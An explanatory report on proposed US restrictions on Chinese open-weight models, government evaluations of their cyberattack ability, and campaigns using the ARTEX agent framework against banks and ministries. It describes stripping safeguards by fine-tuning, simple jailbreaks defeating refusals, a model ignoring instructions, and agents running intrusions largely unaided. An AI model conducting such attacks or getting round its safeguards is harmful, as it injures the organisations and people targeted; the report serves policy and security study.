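# Restricting Chinese Open-Weight AI Models: Effects on Misuse Risk, and the Alternatives

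## Open-weight models from China and the 2026 dispute over restricting them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. Since 2025 Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, and by 2026 some of them could carry out parts of a cyberattack unaided. Officials in the United States began to consider restrictions. Much of the argument that followed was about whether a restriction would keep the models from criminals and hostile states, or only from businesses that obey the law.

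### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the numbers, and for a leading model it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who has the finished numbers and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it again.

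The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through the developer's service or a partner's, so the provider can filter it, look for patterns of abuse, ban the account and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights and finally to weights released with the training code and data. Most models called "open source" come with the weights but not the code or data.

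Someone who downloads the weights escapes the provider's controls. The model keeps whatever refusals its developer trained into it, but the user can remove them by training it on a set of harmful examples, and the developer will probably never know.

Publication also cannot be undone. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, can delete a file, which is a real obstacle for casual users but does not remove the copies people have already made. The developer can release a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. By contrast, a company that misjudges a closed model can switch it off the same day.

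People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer holds in memory. People without the hardware must rent it or buy access from a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own computers. So some users of an open model still depend on a company for access, though not necessarily the one that made the model.

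### Marginal risk, substitutes and two kinds of attacker

Withholding a model that could help an attacker may not prevent an attack, because the attacker may have something else to use. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on what people do with a model after its release. They also warn that releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. As a result, a reviewer who compares each release only with the one before it may well approve them all.

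A substitute is another route to a comparable capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several: stealing weights, buying API access through an intermediary, using a foreign competitor's release, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. Whether a substitute is comparable depends on the task. A model may match the withheld one at finding software flaws but still be no use for running an intrusion from start to finish.

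Attackers differ in how easily they find substitutes for a withheld model. Well-resourced attackers are state agencies or organised criminal groups that are able to obtain one. Opportunistic attackers are people or small groups who attack only if capable tools are cheap and easy to get. Withholding a model delays well-resourced attackers, though perhaps not by much. It may stop opportunistic attackers altogether, which is partly why Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy, even where states find substitutes faster than defenders do. Some attackers will not fit either category, since a teenager can get a substitute from a reseller of stolen accounts.

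### The developers and their reasons

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models. The American debate is mostly about four of them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the leading American systems and the chip designer Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, publishes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its investors include state entities and large technology companies.

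These companies give away expensive models partly because they hope to earn money from related services. Alibaba wants firms that adopt Qwen to rent its cloud computers. DeepSeek has no large cloud of its own and has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Open releases also raise the standing of the laboratories' researchers among their peers abroad. They can also attract foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China but may be willing to run a Chinese model on a server in their own country. In an interview quoted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models".

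Sources disagree about how far the Chinese state directs the release of open-weight models. The government has championed open-source AI since a 2017 national plan. Meinhardt and colleagues describe its support as mostly creating favourable conditions, and think DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state help. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China call open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with state funds and subsidised computing helping to cover the developers' losses. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish weights for commercial reasons while its government finds the result useful.

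The Chinese government may also change its mind. Uren noted reports in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and suspected that it would not let Chinese firms publish powerful models with easily removable safeguards for much longer.

### From Kimi K3 to the House report

American officials had considered restrictions well before Kimi K3. During 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed foreign organisations without a licence. In April 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees opened their investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes it as a response to the growing use of cheap Chinese models and to unauthorised distillation.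 By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The model ranked third in the world on one independent index and cost far less to use than American models of similar ability. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that officials had explored ways, short of a ban, to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the ideas as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings.

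Within days the administration hardened its language. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the charge. Some people with no stake in defending the company also found the evidence thin. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the Anthropic model that officials named, Fable 5, had probably come out too late for Moonshot to distill it.

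The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws a closed company might miss. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and, slightly later than the others, OpenAI.

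Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. The food delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. The letter never mentions China, although the measures under discussion concerned Chinese models. A separate appeal addressed China directly. In it, nearly 200 startups, writing through a new body called the Little Tech Association, asked the administration for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*.

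Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter but published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and argued that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also disputed the letter's optimism about defence, and thought broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders.

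Just Security saw self-interest in the part about distillation, since unproven allegations of copying could become a pretext for removing Anthropic's main open competitors from the market. That suspicion is reasonable, but the point about businesses still holds, because a ban on business use would not stop criminals from using the models.

A new Commerce Department rule in November and American laboratories' efforts to stop distillation also put pressure on Chinese developers by limiting their supply of chips and training material, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

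In findings published on 20 November, the House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that a model would be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because other developers adapt it, rename it and build it into further products. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model, which they describe as highly capable at cyberattack, for a few thousand dollars in computing. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

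No general US ban on Chinese open-weight models was in force by early December 2026. The administration was considering a much milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 November, reported that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the matter. Narrower limits existed. The Pentagon already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, as Senator Tom Cotton pointed out in a letter that summer. Zhipu was on the Entity List, but Hugging Face, an American company, had used one of Zhipu's models in July to investigate a break-in.

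### Misuse and the other worries

People who favour restrictions have several reasons, which they often conflate. Misuse is the concern that criminals or states will use a model to harm others. Most of the other concerns are about harm to the model's own users, and a rule that protects a company from the software it runs does not necessarily protect anyone from an attacker.

Cotton fears backdoors, which are concealed behaviours that the right trigger would set off, and says that audits give only limited assurance against them. Another worry is that a Chinese company could collect data from customers who use its service directly. Running the weights in the United States largely removes that problem, and Airbnb says it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, replies that risks remain even then. He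 is right about backdoors, because any backdoor would be in the weights themselves, wherever they are run.

Dependence on Chinese models could become a problem in the future. Fortune (2026) reported early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to keep their most advanced models from foreign users. If they did, foreign companies could keep running the weights they had already downloaded, but they would not get better ones and might have built a lot of software around the old ones. Another concern is competition, because cheap open models undercut American laboratories that charge for access. This harms the laboratories but benefits buyers.

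Another concern, the Chinese state's own use of AI systems, has little to do with whether models are published. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, separates this use from the risks of the systems' spread abroad. Anthropic's chief fear is military and repressive use by authoritarian governments, and it notes that the most dangerous model may be one that nobody outside the Chinese security services ever sees.

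The proposals serve different aims. A disclosure rule might discourage reliance on Chinese suppliers, but ransomware gangs will not comply with it. Excluding Chinese models from federal contracts protects sensitive systems against backdoors but does not stop attackers from downloading the models. The American open-weight initiative that the House committees want would reduce dependence on Chinese models, but it could increase misuse risk by making another capable model available to everyone, unless someone tests it first. Mandatory testing addresses misuse directly, but a Chinese model that passed would still be foreign and just as cheap, so dependence could continue. Chip controls come closest to serving several aims at once, because they slow the development of both the Chinese state's own models and those that companies release openly. However, they cannot undo the release of Kimi K3,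 whose weights have been public since 27 July.

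## How capable the leading Chinese open models are at cyberattack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two leading open models it tested, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. When AISI gave the new estimate, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but had not yet published its weights.

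To measure the capability gap, AISI gives an open model and several older closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model that scores about the same, and counts the months between the two release dates. The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. Once a closed model shows a new ability, they can expect that a few months later anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities and run it without safeguards.

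### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each calling for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of compiled software does or attacking a website. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

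Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

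AISI trusts the range result less because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a technique the next step requires or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker, because a human operator could probably restart a model that has lost track of its plan but could not supply a technique the operator doesn't know.

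The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, got similar results in its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability.

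However, both institutes matched GLM-5.2 with models that came before a large jump in cyber ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains AISI had recorded since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make similar gains.

The open models were also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's figure is a little misleading because the model didn't get as far. AISI's other comparison is fairer because it covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, and AISI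 bought access to the open models from other providers, so actual costs may differ.

### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. CAISI (2026) describes the assessment as preliminary because the model's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

One of these was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model can exploit each one. At the lowest levels, the model only reaches the faulty code or crashes the program. At higher levels, it can read and change memory that should be out of bounds, and then control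 what the program does next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code they like on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's 32% was all partial credit for progress on many of the flaws.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts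 shows that the model can complete the attack, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Some of the challenges it solved involved browser exploitation, so it has some ability to attack browsers despite its zero on ExploitBench.

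Kimi K3 was therefore better at cyberattack than any earlier open model in these tests, but well short of the best closed ones. Its marginal risk depended on how much more capable it was than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. It was substantially better on the cyber range, where it could sometimes finish an attack that GLM-5.2 could not, but only modestly better at writing exploits.

### GLM-5.3

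Kimi K3 led the open models for about a month. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu put the model's score on CyberGym, which tests how well a model can find known flaws, at 84.5%, higher than that of Anthropic's Fable 5. Selected security partners had access during the delay. Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so anyone may use, change and resell the model.

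In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had first seen that ability in Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders. GLM-5.2 had not made the same advance. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, so on this one measure an open model had nearly matched Mythos about four months later.

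Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it gains if a cheap open rival looks dangerous. But a company gains little by announcing that a free model nearly matches one of its most closely guarded products. More importantly, others who tested GLM-5.3 also found a big improvement.

Japan's AI Safety Institute was one of them, although its first result suggested the opposite. On 2 October it had reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran the same test, ExploitBench, on GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that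 affect how the software connecting the model to the test handles the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34 when it ran the test again.

GLM-5.2 improved only to 3.37 under the new settings, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 achieved code execution on seven tasks. The top tier covers both code execution and taking control of the program's next instruction, and Opus 4.8 reached it on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. Four weeks after its cautious first report, the institute had evidence that a freely available model could write advanced exploits. Seven tasks is still well under the 20 that the best closed models had averaged in July, though the test conditions differed.

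Running the whole benchmark with GLM-5.3 cost about $679, or $16.57 per task. Including the cost of failed tasks, that is roughly $97 for each task on which the model achieved code execution. The model used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to get its first result on a task but cost about half as much, because Zhipu charges less per token. Anthropic's researchers used Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, to produce a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026).

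GLM-5.3 was less impressive at running a whole intrusion. In October, Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, moving between machines inside the simulated networks and writing and repairing its own tools. Irregular had not recorded a better result from an open model. In a different set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine scenarios out of ten.

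### How far the safeguards held

None of the Chinese models' built-in safeguards did much to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals easily. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the range. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. It found that the safeguards allowed exploit development and that someone running their own copy could get around them. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

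Fasano and colleagues found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result too, and the two products are not quite equivalent, because the operator of a closed model can add filters and monitoring around it. But attackers will face the same difference, so the comparison fairly describes what each product offers in practice.

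Better refusals would offer limited protection because users can remove them. The House committees said this would cost a few thousand dollars, which a criminal group could afford but a casual attacker might not bother to spend. Only one person has to pay, however, because others can use the modified copy for free if they find it online. Le Fil IA reported in September that versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards were already circulating. Zhipu's two weeks of restricted access gave its partners a short head start but could not control how people used the model after the weights were released.

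The weak safeguards also affect how to read comparisons between open and closed models. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards before testing to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards on. For someone who can't get around those safeguards, GLM-5.3 may well be the most capable hacking tool available, even though better models exist. Such a person could never have used the closed models for an attack, so the published four-month gap is a better guide to what defenders face than to what a release adds for an opportunistic attacker.

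### Why the estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the model scored as well on Epoch's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Open model | Basis of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
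| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's set of cyber evaluations | about 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's September assessment | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Estimates of four months and seven months imply quite different levels of ability for GLM-5.3. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Six or seven months before August is January or February, about where AISI and CAISI had already placed the clearly weaker GLM-5.2. If Barry counted from the model's release, these estimates can't all be right about the same ability. They most likely measure somewhat different abilities.

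The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. AISI tested one model, GLM-5.2, in two ways and found a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the range. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same pattern, with GLM-5.2 doing best on short tasks. Irregular also thought that GLM-5.3's results on its long scenarios followed a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model eight months older than GLM-5.3. Open models therefore seem to be about four months behind at writing exploits and perhaps seven or eight months behind at running an intrusion from start to finish, though the second figure rests on much less evidence.

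CAISI combines many tests into one score, so the result also depends on which tests it includes. Its method is inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks of some kind would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

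Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about whether open models are further behind in cyber or in general ability. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, which is shorter than the gap it found in cyber. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in general ability and four in cyber. This makes it hard to say whether Chinese developers are unusually strong or weak in cyber.

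Token limits seem to matter less than one might expect, at least for the short tasks. AISI repeated its comparison on the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The number of attempts matters more. Japan's institute tried each ExploitBench task once and got 8.34 for GLM-5.3, while CAISI tried each three times, kept the best result and got about 9.8. Zhipu itself reported 8.70. According to the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu ran CyberGym with maximum reasoning effort and no time limit, which are generous conditions.

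Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, a model looked harmless, but it wrote working exploits after the institute changed three settings. The institute could not determine which setting made the difference. The software around a model can matter nearly as much as the model. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's own tooling solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Some of that difference may come from the tooling.

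AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Attackers have more time than testers and can give a downloaded model any tools, information or further training they like. A poor test result is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe, and the true gap is probably somewhat shorter than a quick test suggests.

Memorization, by contrast, can inflate scores. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so a model may have seen the analysis, the fix or even a working exploit during training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. The model often wrote out remembered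 code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models remember code too, so the effect on the gap between open and closed models is unclear, but the absolute scores probably overstate how well any of these models would do on unfamiliar software.

Finally, the length of the gap depends on which closed model counts as the frontier. Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders when it appeared in April, so April is the starting point for measuring how much warning defenders get. The gap is shorter if it is measured from when the public first had access to an ability, which is when a company put a comparable model on general sale.

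### What a network without defenders cannot show

In "The Last Ones", no one monitors the network, no security software blocks the intruder, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists, and the exercise starts with the attacker already inside the network.

So the range can't show whether a model would go unnoticed, which matters most for models that usually fail. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. On the simulated network, the nine failures only used up tokens, but on a real one, any of them might alert the company, which could then shut the intruder out. The range also can't show how a model would do against a well-run network with no planted weakness. CAISI and AISI therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems.

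There are many such systems, though, and an attacker who doesn't care which company he hits can try hundreds and pursue those where the attack works. He can also help the model when it gets stuck, which the testers did not do. Tests in which the model works alone on a cyber range may therefore understate what a competent criminal could do with it, even though they overstate what the model could do to a bank.

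ExploitBench is artificial in a different way, because it runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser, including a sandbox that limits what an attacker can do after compromising V8. Japan's institute pointed out that an exploit that takes over V8 in the test would not necessarily get through those protections, let alone take control of the computer. It also noted that the benchmark does not test whether a model can discover new flaws.

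A test by Epoch AI was closer to real conditions. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update, and anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Because the fixes revealed the flaws, the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws in a browser. But an attacker with this ability doesn't need to find unknown flaws if he can attack before users receive the update.

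## What attackers have done with open models

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that hacking frameworks had become widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. But an AI agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run against many targets at once.

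The NCSC has no security product to sell, so its finding is the best general evidence that these attacks have become more common. Some of the increase may be due to organisations recognising more attacks after reading about the first big cases. The finding also doesn't show how much open models contributed, because it groups them with resold access, much of which would still be available if open models were restricted. The individual cases give a better idea of which models attackers used, how they got them and what else they could have used.

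### ARTEX

Most of the well-documented cases involve an attack framework, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion under light human direction. In November, the NCSC named ARTEX as the predominant one. A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn had published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, earlier that year. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), its page said people should use it for learning and local testing, not against live systems.

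ARTEX has no model of its own. The user connects one, which can be open, such as DeepSeek, or closed, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A main agent assigns work to planner and worker agents, which keep a shared record of what they find out about the target. When one way in fails, they try another.

In early October, ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the code and ended support for it after security companies had linked the tool to attacks on South Korean banks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This had little visible effect. Other people's English and Korean adaptations stayed online, and about a week later a Chinese espionage group began its largest known campaign with ARTEX. As with published weights, people who already had a copy kept it. Martin notes that the FBI has warned of criminals and state-sponsored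 groups using the tool.

### Vapor Panda

Vapor Panda is the name that CrowdStrike, an American security company, gives to a Chinese group it has tracked since 2021. On 17 October the group started using the ARTEX framework, and over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

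The group targeted 200 organisations, but most of them may have kept it out. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders broke into nine and continued operating inside them. It saw attempts to guess passwords or scan for credentials at 12 or more others. The confirmed success rate was therefore under 5%, although nine intrusions in 11 days would be a good result for a small team of spies.

A human operator ran the campaign, giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. The agents did most of the work in between, and in one intrusion the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. Their techniques were familiar. To get into a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 data export. The organisation had probably never replaced the keys, and a competent person could have used them to get in without AI. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers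 Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the tool let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand, while the group's basic mission stayed the same.

If DeepSeek had never published its weights, Vapor Panda would probably have done much the same thing. The Hacker News describes the group as state-sponsored, so no American rule binds it. DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service, and a Chinese state group could use that service or perhaps obtain an unpublished model. The group already had the second commercial model, too. But it might have lost the low price. In AISI's comparison of short tasks, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state agency can afford that to attack a foreign ministry, but at that price it might not have gone after 200 targets.

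This account rests largely on CrowdStrike's word. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a news article of 3 November, points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike also sells security software, and its finding that the operators told their agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor helps to promote it. Still, a careful intruder would do that, and CrowdStrike had the agents' transcripts because the group's server had intermittently exposed them. Arghire's *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (2026) says that Microsoft had separately reported on another Chinese state group, Storm-0940, which used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The two companies are unlikely to have both invented the same trend.

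### The South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korean banks, by contrast, may have been the work of one young man. They ran from late September to early October 2026 and targeted at least nine banks, by AsiaOne's count. Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Most were customers of two lenders, Yegaram Savings Bank (about 40,000) and Shinhan Bank (about 25,000), while KB Kookmin Bank lost data on 119 people. The stolen records included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories.

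CrowdStrike traced the attacks to servers where the attacker had left files publicly accessible. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the files showed that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran some Claude Code sessions on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, an American commercial model. Zhipu had published the GLM-5.3 weights only about a month before.

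News coverage tended to say the attacker used "Claude", which may be only partly right. Claude Code is a program that users can connect to other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says it was unclear which model powered the remaining sessions. An investigator who found only the program's name in a log could easily blame the wrong developer.

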